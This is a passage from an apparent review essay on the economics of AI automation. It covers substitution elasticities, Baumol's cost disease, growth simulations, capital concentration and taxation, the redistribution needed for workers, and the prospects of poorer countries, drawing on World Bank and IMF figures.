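That figure is too low as a forecast, because the calculation leaves the output of all other tasks unchanged, as if the people who used to do cognitive work sat idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the labour in those tasks would double. With σ at 0.3 and no additional machines, output would then rise by about 48%. The actual gain is probably between the two figures, since an accountant cannot quickly become an electrician.

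### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967, the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth take up a growing share. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this "cost disease" to AI and concludes that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

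Suppose an economy has only factories and nursing, each with half of the workers and half of the spending, and σ is 0.5. Factory workers become 10% more productive every year, while nurses' productivity stays the same. At first the economy grows by about 5% a year. Factory goods keep getting cheaper, so after 20 years they take up only 28% of spending, and growth is down to 2.8%. After 50 years, more than nine-tenths of workers are nurses and growth is about 0.8%, even though factory productivity is still rising by 10% a year.

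Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Their share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though firms now use vastly more computing power. Jones and Tonetti take this as evidence that σ is below 1. But the figures come from a 2024 release, so they leave out most of the spending on AI data centres. They also cover computers that mostly needed a person to use them.

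Continued automation can offset the cost disease. In the nursing example, growth would recover if machines learned to do some of the nursing, because all the nurses could then work on the remaining tasks. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over the same percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, the economy can grow at a steady rate forever. In their own example, labour still receives about two-thirds of income even when people do only a tiny fraction of the tasks. This could explain why two centuries of automation have neither sped up growth nor eliminated wages.

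### What automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti use the same mechanism to measure how much automation has contributed to American growth. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. As people concentrate on fewer tasks, they get more done in each. With σ at 0.3, this alone makes labour about 2.4% more effective every year (1.7 ÷ 0.7).

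According to official statistics, labour became 2.3% more effective a year. On that figure, people getting better at any given task and every other source of growth except machines together contributed nothing. Machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

This is why growth falls so much in the calculation that keeps automation at its 1950 level. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the third of tasks they already did. The output of those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%, and further improvements in machines would have added little to growth. TFP growth would have lost about 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points a year, the 87% already mentioned.

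How much growth is credited to automation depends on what counts as automation. A firm replaces a worker when a machine becomes just as cheap, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that automation contributes nothing to growth if only the switch is counted.

It also depends heavily on two uncertain inputs:

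| Assumption | How much faster machines improved than people, in points a year | TFP growth lost without automation after 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (main estimate) | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, half as much automation | 0.1 | not given |

A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen. In the last row, machines improve hardly any faster than people, so by the same formula automation would have contributed almost nothing.

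The estimate of automation is the weaker of the two inputs because it comes from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti had the chatbot list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, then estimate the fraction of each task done by machines in various years. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Some of the instructions also need correcting, such as those for the car industry, which refer to the fraction of farms that have automated a task.

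The list includes only tasks people already did in 1950, so it leaves out new kinds of work, which Autor and colleagues found to be very important. In this model, a new way of working counts as a better method for an old task, so driving a tractor still counts as tilling the soil.

The results have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines had improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people across the sectors they studied, but by March they had lowered the figure to 3. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution to growth at "around half". The direction of the result is believable, because machines plainly have improved faster than people, but the 87% figure is only a rough guess.

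### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then add the feedback from research and run the model forward from 2020. In one simulation, machines keep improving at the pace they have across American business. In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Like American business since 1950 | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
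| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | already infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

These numbers come from the March 2026 draft. Jones's slides from May show slightly faster growth in the first simulation and much faster growth in the second, where it reaches 13% by 2040.

The second simulation is meant as an extreme case, but growth still takes 40 years to explode, because machines must first take over the last few tasks. If the whole economy did not begin to behave like the computer industry until 2030, the explosion would come around 2070.

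In the first simulation, Φ is 0.95, just under the value at which growth explodes. That figure depends on capital's long-run share of income, which Jones and Tonetti give as about 36%. But their formula and printed parameters give 41%, which would raise Φ to about 1.13. Growth would then eventually explode in this simulation too, though probably not for a very long time. Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

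In both simulations, the labour share collapses only if machines take over every task, which is also when growth explodes. While growth is slow, people still do the tasks that hold it back, and labour keeps more than half of income. Neither simulation produces the combination that would make workers poor, a much smaller share of an economy that has hardly grown. This is reassuring about the average worker, but not about people who lose their jobs and cannot do the remaining work.

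AI could do harm quickly even if its benefits arrive slowly. Jones warns that when every link in a chain is necessary, breaking one can do great damage, and that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### How quickly machines will take over the last tasks

Critics of this work mostly accept that bottlenecks slow growth. They dispute how long the bottlenecks will last.

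Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks together. In reality, inventors have a strong reason to work on bottlenecks because bottlenecks are expensive. If electricians become the scarcest workers in the economy, whoever builds a robot electrician will make a fortune. A single stock of ideas also rules out AI that improves itself faster than it improves everything else. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, that loop produces a singularity within six years. Both objections are strong. The hardest tasks will attract more effort as the others are automated, although a high price does not make a problem solvable.

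Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose number grows with investment in AI. This would change the model's results less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already fully replace people at any task they can do. The results depend on how soon machines become able to do the remaining tasks.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate a trend in which machines take over tasks gradually and many difficult ones remain for a long time. Bayesian Investor argues that this trend comes from a period when machines were single-purpose. A robot able to learn any job would take over the remaining tasks all at once, and Bayesian Investor expects such robots around 2030.

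Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. To cut that to 1% within ten years, machines would have to take over about a quarter of the remaining tasks every year. In the computer industry, one of the fastest to automate in their data, machines took over about 4% of the remaining tasks a year.

The post's evidence is mainly that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks on a computer. This progress has been very fast, and data that end in 2023 cannot reflect it. Expecting similar progress in physical work is a much bigger step. Bayesian Investor argues that robots now need ordinary hardware engineering and training data rather than new insights, but offers little evidence that five years is enough time to provide them.

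Jones and Tonetti give examples of work they expect people to do for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor replies that some of these tasks may stay with people, but that growth does not need them. This is right about growth in the number of robots and factories. But if people want more and better care as they get richer, and only people can provide it, living standards will rise much more slowly than the number of robots. Bayesian Investor also goes too far in claiming that σ stops mattering once no bottleneck is human, because Bayesian Investor expects energy to become a bottleneck, and σ determines how much a shortage of energy would limit output.

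Jones bases his case for a slow transition mainly on history. In his May slides, he notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and that driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005. Even so, he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but over 30 years rather than 5.

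Driverless cars could do most of a driver's job long before they could do all of it. They are weaker evidence about machines that can learn many jobs, because each earlier technology had to make that progress one task at a time. Growth well above 2% a year now looks more likely than the first simulation suggests, because AI is already taking over computer work faster than the historical trend. Growth of 30% a year would also require robots that can do nearly all physical work cheaply, which nobody has built yet.

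### Signs of an approaching singularity

If growth were about to explode, some signs might appear in economic statistics first. Trammell and Korinek point out that the growth rate and labour's share of income have both stayed roughly constant since the Industrial Revolution, and that full automation would break both patterns. If machines were becoming good substitutes for people, spending on computing should also be growing as a share of the economy instead of shrinking.

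In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus used data of this kind to test whether a singularity was near and concluded that it was not. He thought the main question was how easily information can replace other inputs, which is again a question about σ.

The newer figures that Jones and Tonetti use are mixed. Capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as one would expect before a singularity. But growth did not speed up, and the share of income going to computers fell. The figures end before AI could have had much effect.

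Such tests may also give little warning. In the slower of the two simulations, growth is nearly the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever. Economists could not tell from the statistics which future was coming until machines had few tasks left to take over.

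## Who would own the machines, and how much redistribution is needed

If machines did all the work, most people would live on what they owned or on what a government gave them. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), expect that unless governments tax capital heavily, nearly everything will end up belonging to whoever is richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs. They build on the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in a 2013 book that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. He reasoned that rich people save more of their income than others and earn higher returns on their savings.

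### Why saving by the rich has limited inequality so far

Trammell and Patel agree with most economists that Piketty was wrong about the past. Machines have so far needed workers, so each extra machine has earned less than the one before. If owners double the value of their machines from $100 million to $200 million and the yearly return falls from 10% to 4%, their combined income falls from $10 million to $8 million, while wages rise.

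Capital's share of income falls in this way whenever the elasticity of substitution σ between capital and labour is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports a low σ, at least for the United States. They add that capital's share in rich countries stayed between 20% and 40% for centuries, which would be a strange coincidence if machines could easily have replaced people.

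Under full automation, the return on capital stays high however many robots there are, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Ownership matters much more for inequality in such an economy, because robots would bring in nearly all income. Two firms produce 60–80% of America's carrots today, but this hardly affects inequality because carrots bring in a tiny part of all income.

### Who owns capital now, and who would own it later

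Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Shares in public companies are more concentrated still:

| American households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock, 2023 |
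|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing. An ordinary house would still give its owner somewhere to live, but Trammell and Patel expect it to gain little value from automation, because it helps produce neither robots nor the luxuries that rich people would want.

If everybody saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people save different fractions of their income. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and robots earn 20% a year. One family reinvests 90% of its income, so its wealth grows by 18% a year, while the other reinvests half and grows its wealth by 10%. After 50 years the first family is about 33 times richer.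 Today the second family's children could partly catch up by working, and the first family's investments would raise the children's wages, but under full automation they could not catch up this way.

The rich may also earn higher returns. Young companies often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. New founders now reduce the dominance of old fortunes, but if AI systems started companies instead, the people who already own capital would own the new companies too. This part of the argument is less certain because, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge, AI might also help small investors pool their money and judge private firms.

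The argument about patience holds even if only a few families keep saving more than everyone else. Few families have managed this for long, because heirs spend the money, divide it or give it away. Trammell and Patel expect wider use of trusts that restrict what heirs can spend. Even the high pay of the entertainers in Trammell's later essay for Forethought would do little to prevent this concentration of wealth.

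AI systems themselves might be the owners. One commenter on the essay argues that they would understand new kinds of capital better than human investors do, and that people's share of all capital could fall to roughly zero.

### The capital tax and who would pay it

Trammell and Patel want a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would especially tax large inheritances. They argue that people seem to care less about their heirs' money than about their own, so taxing inheritances would do less to discourage saving.

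The tax would have to be worldwide because investors can put their new machines elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the second country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes a year or less. Investment would also be easier to move because robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers.

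Even a worldwide tax would slow growth by leaving less to reinvest. If robots earn 20% a year and their owners reinvest everything, there are 38 times as many robots after 20 years. If the government takes half of those earnings and the people who receive the money spend it, there are 6.7 times as many.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts both the forecast and the tax. He finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, but thinks it might stop at 70% or 80%. To reach 100%, capital has to keep growing relative to labour forever, so the next machine must always earn more than investors require. (He gives perfect substitution between people and machines as another route, but in Korinek and Suh's model the labour share then reaches zero only if machines multiply without limit.)

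Fast progress raises the return investors require from their machines, because it makes the machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, a machine has to earn 33% of its value a year.

This is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because old machines become obsolete when new ones are cheaper or better. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and produces $25,000 a year, and this 25% return is too low to attract investment. If the price falls by a quarter every year, the same output gives a return of 33% after one year and 44% after two. Obsolescence can therefore delay investment, but it can't stop it forever as long as a machine's output keeps its value. Albrecht's better reasons for doubt are that land and energy are limited and that buyers may pay less and less for each additional chip. Yet even if labour kept 20% of income, most of the rest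 would go to the few people who own most of the capital.

His objection to the tax is more serious. Suppose savers will provide any amount of capital for a return of 5% after tax, and none for less. With a 50% tax, machines have to earn 10% before tax, so firms do without any that would earn less. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. In a standard model with σ at 1, capital's share at 40% and no depreciation, wages fall by 37%, and workers are 16% worse off even if the government gives them all the revenue. A worldwide tax does not prevent this, because savers can still spend their money instead of investing it.

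The objection that taxing capital lowers wages applies mainly while machines need workers. Under full automation, wages no longer depend on the number of machines. Albrecht argues that capital cannot both accumulate explosively and stay put when governments tax it. But capital accumulates without limit only if its return stays above the minimum that savers accept. If robots earn 40% after depreciation and savers want 5%, a tax that takes half the return still leaves 20%, so investment will continue, though more slowly. A heavy capital tax could therefore hurt workers if it came decades too early, but help them once machines could do everything.

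Governments could tax other things instead. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving. Trammell and Patel accept this in a note added after publication, but object that it would leave a few people in control of the capital. Taxes on land and minerals would not slow growth or drive anything abroad, but only about 5% of income goes to the owners of natural resources. Some change to the tax system will be necessary whatever governments think of inequality. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out that rich countries raise most of their revenue from labour income, which may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

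### How automation could make later generations poorer

Automation could also do lasting harm by cutting the wages that young people save from. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) describes an economy in which young people start with no skills or machines. They spend half their wages and invest the other half in training and machines, which support them in old age. Machines compete with unskilled young workers but make skilled older workers more productive.

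One day the machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive. The people who are then old own the machines and the skills, and do extremely well. The wage of the young falls at once from 5.10 to 2.53. They save less, so the next generation finds fewer machines and skilled workers to work with, and its wage is only 2.03. It stays there:

| | Before | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Wage when young | 5.10 | 2.03 |
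| Consumption when young | 2.55 | 1.02 |
| Consumption when old | 13.0 | 20.6 |
| Lifetime wellbeing | 5.76 | 4.58 |

The consumption figures follow from the wages and returns in the model. Sachs and Kotlikoff give one parameter as 0.5, but their published results fit a value of 0.6. The fall in wellbeing is equivalent to consuming about 20% less at every age. Later generations are much poorer when young but richer when old, so "misery" is too strong a word. Old people in the model also never give or leave anything to the young, although parents who did could undo much of the harm.

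Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, give a simpler version. Savers can buy either robots, which need no workers, or ordinary machines, which do. When robots become more productive, savers switch to them, and workers have fewer machines to work with. Wages fall, but savings earn more. Every later generation loses if

a ÷ (1 − a) > s

where a is capital's share of income in the part of the economy that uses workers, and s is the fraction of income that young people save. If a is one-third, the left side is 0.5, so they lose unless they save at least half. With a saving rate of 30%, doubling the productivity of robots cuts wages by 29%, and the overall loss is equivalent to consuming about 13% less.

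Transfers can reverse this result. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old generation when productivity jumps, keeps them as a public fund and pays the income to the young. The old still gain, and later generations' wellbeing ends up at 16.4, nearly three times the original level. In a simulation by Sachs and colleagues, a tax of about 70% on capital income pays for grants that keep young people's income steady, and every generation is better off than it would be without the better robots. If robots become productive enough, later generations can gain even without transfers, because rising demand for goods that only people can make pushes wages up.

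These capital taxes work, while Albrecht's lowers wages, because the models make opposite assumptions about saving. Sachs and colleagues assume that young people save a fixed fraction of their income whatever the return, so giving them money increases investment. Albrecht assumes that savers stop investing as soon as the return drops below a fixed minimum. Real savers are probably somewhere in between. A single levy on an unexpected windfall does little harm under either assumption, but investors would invest less if they expected another levy.

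### How far the labour share can fall before workers lose

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the amount of redistribution needed would be manageable. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, compares an economy with AI to one that grows by 2% a year per person and pays 60% of its income to labour. Labour income after ten years is the same in both if labour's share with AI is

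60% × (1.02 ÷ (1 + growth with AI))^10

If AI raises growth to 5%, workers' share of income can fall to about 45% before workers as a group lose anything. At 10% growth, it can fall to about 28%. If it falls further, the government has to transfer the difference to workers to keep them from losing.

Tabarrok applies this to three scenarios. The growth rates and shares also show how much the incomes of workers and owners would change from today's level, before any transfer:

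| Scenario | Growth per year | Labour share after ten years | Labour income | Owners' income | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 60% | +22% | +22% | none |
| Pessimistic economist | 2.1% | 56.6% | +16% | +34% | 2.7% of GDP |
| Optimistic economist | 4.1% | 51.4% | +28% | +82% | none |
| Technology optimist | 10% | 22.9% | −1% | +400% | 5.3% of GDP |

In the last scenario, AI displaces three-quarters of labour income, but a transfer of 5.3% of a much larger GDP is enough to give workers what they would have had without AI. That goal is modest, since it would leave workers 22% better off than today and owners with well over four times their present income. Compensating workers this way would do little about the inequality that worries Trammell and Patel.

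The totals also don't show what happens to particular workers. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), Tabarrok discusses a scenario by economists at Anthropic in which total labour income in 2030 is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. Restoring the pay of cognitive occupations would still take about 9% of GDP.

Tabarrok thinks this figure overstates how hard the adjustment would be, because retiring accountants do not need to become nurses and young people can choose nursing from the start. He admits that this will not help much by 2030. Governments could also tax consumption instead of labour. If labour gets 45% of income and does 45% of the consuming, each dollar of tax shifted this way leaves workers 55 cents better off. But owners probably save more of their income than workers do, so workers' share of consumption would be higher. If it were 60%, they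 would gain only 40 cents. An accountant without a job would pay the higher consumption tax and get nothing from the cut in labour tax.

He argues that governments can find such sums, citing American unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and the roughly 5% of GDP that Britain paid when it abolished slavery. But Britain paid the slaveowners, so it is a poor precedent for compensating workers.

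### Low wages with high living standards

Barnett thinks wages could fall below subsistence, but he still expects full automation to make most people much richer. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that wages measure living standards well only because most people now live on them. All three work at Mechanize, a company that sells automation, and the essay ends with a job advertisement.

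They compare the future of adults to the history of child labour. Poor farming families needed their children to work. As machines made families richer, parents sent children to school instead, and governments banned most child labour. Rich countries have also increased spending on pensions, health care and other social programmes from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% now.

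Barnett and colleagues also compare an automated economy to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month. In their analogy, machines would replace the migrants and everyone else would live like Qatari citizens. They calculate that if American GDP and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

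The calculation shows that full automation could easily pay for high living standards, but it doesn't show that everyone would get them. Tax revenue would not grow in step with GDP if it still came mainly from wages. Barnett and colleagues also expect even small amounts of capital to provide a comfortable living, but a quarter of Americans have none. They concede that such people might starve, but consider the risk small in rich democracies because welfare programmes would keep expanding. They argue that the rich would have abolished progressive income taxes long ago if they could block redistribution. But those taxes developed while governments and companies needed people's work, and full automation would end that need.

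### Whether people could keep a claim to a share

Drago and Laine's central argument in The Intelligence Curse is that states build schools and companies pay well largely because productive people bring in taxes and profits. If AI brought in the money instead, governments and companies would have little reason to spend it on people. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but nobody would have an incentive to fund the schools.

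Their evidence comes from countries that depend on oil or mineral income. Equatorial Guinea and Oman each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money. Norway saved its oil income in a public fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen.

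Income that does not depend on people's work can still reach them. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and The Intelligence Curse cites research showing that countries which were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage oil did elsewhere. Today's rich democracies resemble Norway more than Equatorial Guinea in this respect. But even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Drago and Laine think that Oman's ruler shared oil wealth partly because he feared a revolt, and that surveillance and cheap drones could make revolts hopeless.

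Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier while democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need high rewards to encourage hard work. They also suggest that people could keep some power because they could cause destruction, for instance with biological weapons. This second argument is the weakest part of their essay, because such weapons threaten people more than machines, as the commenter who doubts that people would keep their capital also points out. A government that feared its citizens would also have a reason to control them more tightly.

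Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that countries already support many people who do not work. Every rich country makes large transfers to the old and the disabled. This is evidence against the idea that only useful workers get paid, although most workers expect to grow old and so have reason to vote for pensions. It is harder to know what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

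Trammell and Ho compare ways of sharing the income by how much control they would give citizens. With a universal basic income, people receive cash but own none of the machines. With a sovereign wealth fund like Norway's, the state owns shares and can use them to influence companies, even companies that move abroad. With universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares and can vote them directly.

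A capital tax that pays for a basic income could equalise incomes just as well as handing out shares. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that the owners of capital would have an incentive to evade the tax and to lobby for the payments to grow more slowly than the economy. Owning shares protects people from both risks, provided they do not sell them. Ownership offers less protection against a government that ignores its own laws, because a state that could cancel a basic income could probably confiscate shares too.

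Trammell and Ho therefore consider giving citizens devices that could switch off some of the machines, much as workers can now go on strike. They admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and that mistakes could be extremely dangerous.

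## What automation would mean for poorer countries

A capital tax or a public fund usually shares income only among people who live under the same government. About 6.8 billion people live in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), while most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. An American who loses a job to a machine can at least vote for a share of the income it generates, but a garment worker in Bangladesh has no vote in the country where the machine's owner pays tax. If automation leaves most people poor, most of them will probably live in countries that own few of the machines.

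The worldwide capital tax that Trammell and Patel want would not solve this by itself, because governments would still have to send the money abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, point out that no global system for such payments exists and governments mostly care about their own citizens. Alaska's oil fund, for example, pays only Alaskans. Korinek and Stiglitz would nonetheless welcome a worldwide basic income.

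Automation also threatens the usual way out of poverty. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to stick to growing rice, but it used its cheap labour to make simple factory goods for export, then moved on to more complex products. Much of East Asia grew rich this way, because the factories brought in jobs, skills, tax revenue and foreign currency. Korinek and Stiglitz think such exports can no longer sustain a country's growth by themselves. The jobs that are easiest to move abroad are often the easiest to automate, and an automated factory can move back to a rich country. They also caution that such forecasts can be wrong, as when the economist Gunnar Myrdal predicted in the late 1960s that Asia would never develop.

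### How better machines can make a country poorer

A country's *terms of trade* are the amount of imports it gets for a given amount of exports. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, a poor country owns no capital and exports goods made with simple labour. World output is

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

where K is the world's capital, L is its labour and α is capital's share of income. The poor country lives on its wages, which are (1 − α) × Y ÷ L for each worker. Automation raises α.

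Suppose a rich and a poor country have equally many workers, the rich one owns all the capital, and there are two units of capital per worker in the world as a whole. Automation then raises capital's share from 35% to 45%:

| | Before | Right after automation | After investment has caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| World income | 100 | 107.2 | 139.3 |
| Rich country | 67.5 | 77.7 | 101.0 |
| Poor country | 32.5 | 29.5 | 38.3 |

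At first the rich country gains 10.2 and the poor one loses 3.0. If they were regions of one country, the government could make up the loss by taxing the gain at 30%. The loss depends on how scarce capital is. With ten units of capital per worker, the same change would immediately raise the poor country's income by about 7%.

The last column shows the outcome once investors have built enough machines to bring the return back to its old level. The poor country is then better off than before. This is Caselli and Manning's theorem, and Korinek and Stiglitz accept the result except where land or minerals are scarce.

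A temporary loss can still be a disaster for people who have no savings. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a crowded country that exports cheap factory goods and buys food with the proceeds. If machines elsewhere make those goods more cheaply, the country's wages could fall below the cost of food long before new investment raises them again.

Countries that export oil or metals could lose in the same way if AI helps factories use less of them. But Korinek and Stiglitz find that if machines could replace people completely, the gains from higher productivity would in the long run go to the owners of natural resources. Some poor countries with large mineral deposits might then do very well, at least in national income.

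Market power could widen the gap. Copying software costs almost nothing, so one company can serve the whole world, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect the profits to collect in a few "superstar countries". Poorer countries used to learn a lot from publicly funded research, but private companies now hold much of the knowledge about AI. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that selling data would earn enough to make up for lost exports.

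### Why robots go where wages are high

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have put numbers on the gap. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, model a rich and a poor country that can use the same robots, a word they use for all technology that replaces workers, including software. In the basic version the countries differ only in total factor productivity, which makes the rich one 15 times as rich per person. Its higher wages make robots more worthwhile:

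robots per worker (rich ÷ poor) = (wage in rich country ÷ wage in poor country)^σ

Robots initially earn 4% of income in the rich country. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers, is 3, wages there are about 14 times as high as in the poor country, so its firms use about 2,800 times as many robots per worker. In the poor country, robots earn only about 0.02% of income.

Alonso and colleagues then double the productivity of robots everywhere. They report that the rich country's income rises by 39% in the long run when σ is 3, and their formulas give the other values:

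| σ between robots and workers | Rich country's income | Poor country's income | Income gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5% | +5% | 15-fold |
| 2 | +15% | +1% | 17-fold |
| 3 | +39% | +0.1% | 21-fold |

The poor country gains almost nothing because it uses hardly any robots. It falls behind, but in this version it does not become poorer.

However, the poor country can become poorer before it gains. When σ is 3, its savers send their money abroad to pay for robots, so its own capital stock shrinks and its output and wages fall for a time. A ban on investing abroad would prevent most of this, but it would also eliminate nearly all of the country's long-run gain in consumption, which comes from owning a share of the rich country's robots.

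A permanent loss requires further assumptions. In a version of the model with two kinds of goods and two kinds of workers, robots replace unskilled workers but make skilled ones more productive. The poor country specialises in goods that need unskilled labour, robots push down the price of those goods, and the country's income can fall permanently. Alonso and colleagues note that the price would rise instead if robots replaced skilled workers. This matters now because language models mostly do the work of educated people.

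The size of the effect is very uncertain. Across 43 countries in 2010, those with 1% higher factory wages had about 1.65% more industrial robots per worker, which is consistent with a σ above 1 but is only a correlation. Middle-income countries also raised their share of the world's industrial robots from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, mostly because of China, so low wages do not rule out rapid automation. The model also gives extreme results when robots improve a lot. With σ at 3, a second doubling of robot productivity would raise the rich country's income to nearly 500 times its starting level.

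### Cheap expertise

Poor countries have plenty of labour but few doctors, agricultural advisers and trained teachers. The core of the optimistic case, which the World Bank makes at length, is that AI could make expertise cheaper, and expertise is something these countries lack rather than something they sell.

Poor countries could use AI without building the most advanced models themselves. Companies have released models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama for anyone to download, and local developers can adapt them to their own languages without spending billions. Farmers and pupils can then use the models through voice calls or text messages on a basic phone. This access might not last, since the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020.

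The World Bank cites several field results:

| Place | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Maths tutor by text message, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months | Nearly a full year of learning, for about $5 a pupil |
| Kenya | Chatbot for mothers, in a randomised trial across 40 health facilities | Mothers knew more and sought care more often |
| Kenya | WhatsApp adviser for small businesses | Helped only businesses that were already doing well |
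| Telangana, India | AI weather forecasts for farmers | Some farmers spent up to a third more on their farms, others saved up to $560 |
| Bangladesh | AI-generated images to screen for a complication of diabetes | Nearly 40% more patients screened per day |

The result from Ghana is remarkable for the price, if it holds up elsewhere. Both that study and the trial with Kenyan mothers date from 2024, so they tested much weaker AI than is available now. In Sierra Leone, teachers increasingly used an AI assistant on WhatsApp instead of searching the web, which shows that they found it useful but not that their pupils learned more.

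Other projects went badly because they used tools built for other places. In Nigeria, an AI system trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. In Bangladesh, a system that used mobile phone records was worse than the usual methods at finding poor households.

These results are about learning, health care and farm decisions rather than national income. The World Bank acknowledges that definitive evidence of faster growth or better services at scale is hard to find. It also reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure whether it improves patients' health or the quality or efficiency of care. Better schooling raises incomes only as long as somebody will pay for educated work. Cheap tutors are therefore a good reason for optimism about the next decade or so, but Korinek and Stiglitz's worry about machines that can do everything remains.

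Poorer countries also have fewer office jobs to lose. But those jobs are often middle-class, and countries such as India and the Philippines have built an industry on answering calls and processing data for foreign companies. On one large freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. But some studies cited by the World Bank suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, and others find no measurable effect.

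### What international bodies expect

Recent reports estimate both how many jobs AI could affect (exposure scores) and what would happen to income (growth scenarios), and the two are easy to confuse. The figures below come from the World Bank's report; its press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026); and *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues.

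| | Poorer countries | Rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure** | | |
| Jobs that generative AI could automate (World Bank) | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Jobs that AI could make more productive (World Bank) | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Jobs highly exposed to AI, for better or worse (Cerutti and colleagues) | 26% in low-income countries, 42% in emerging markets | 60% |
| **Income** | | |
| Yearly potential growth in the 2020s without AI and in the most optimistic AI scenario (World Bank) | 4.1% and 4.9% | 1.2% and 3.6% |
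| Extra GDP after ten years (Cerutti and colleagues) | As little as half the gain of rich countries | 1.9% to 5.6% in the United States |

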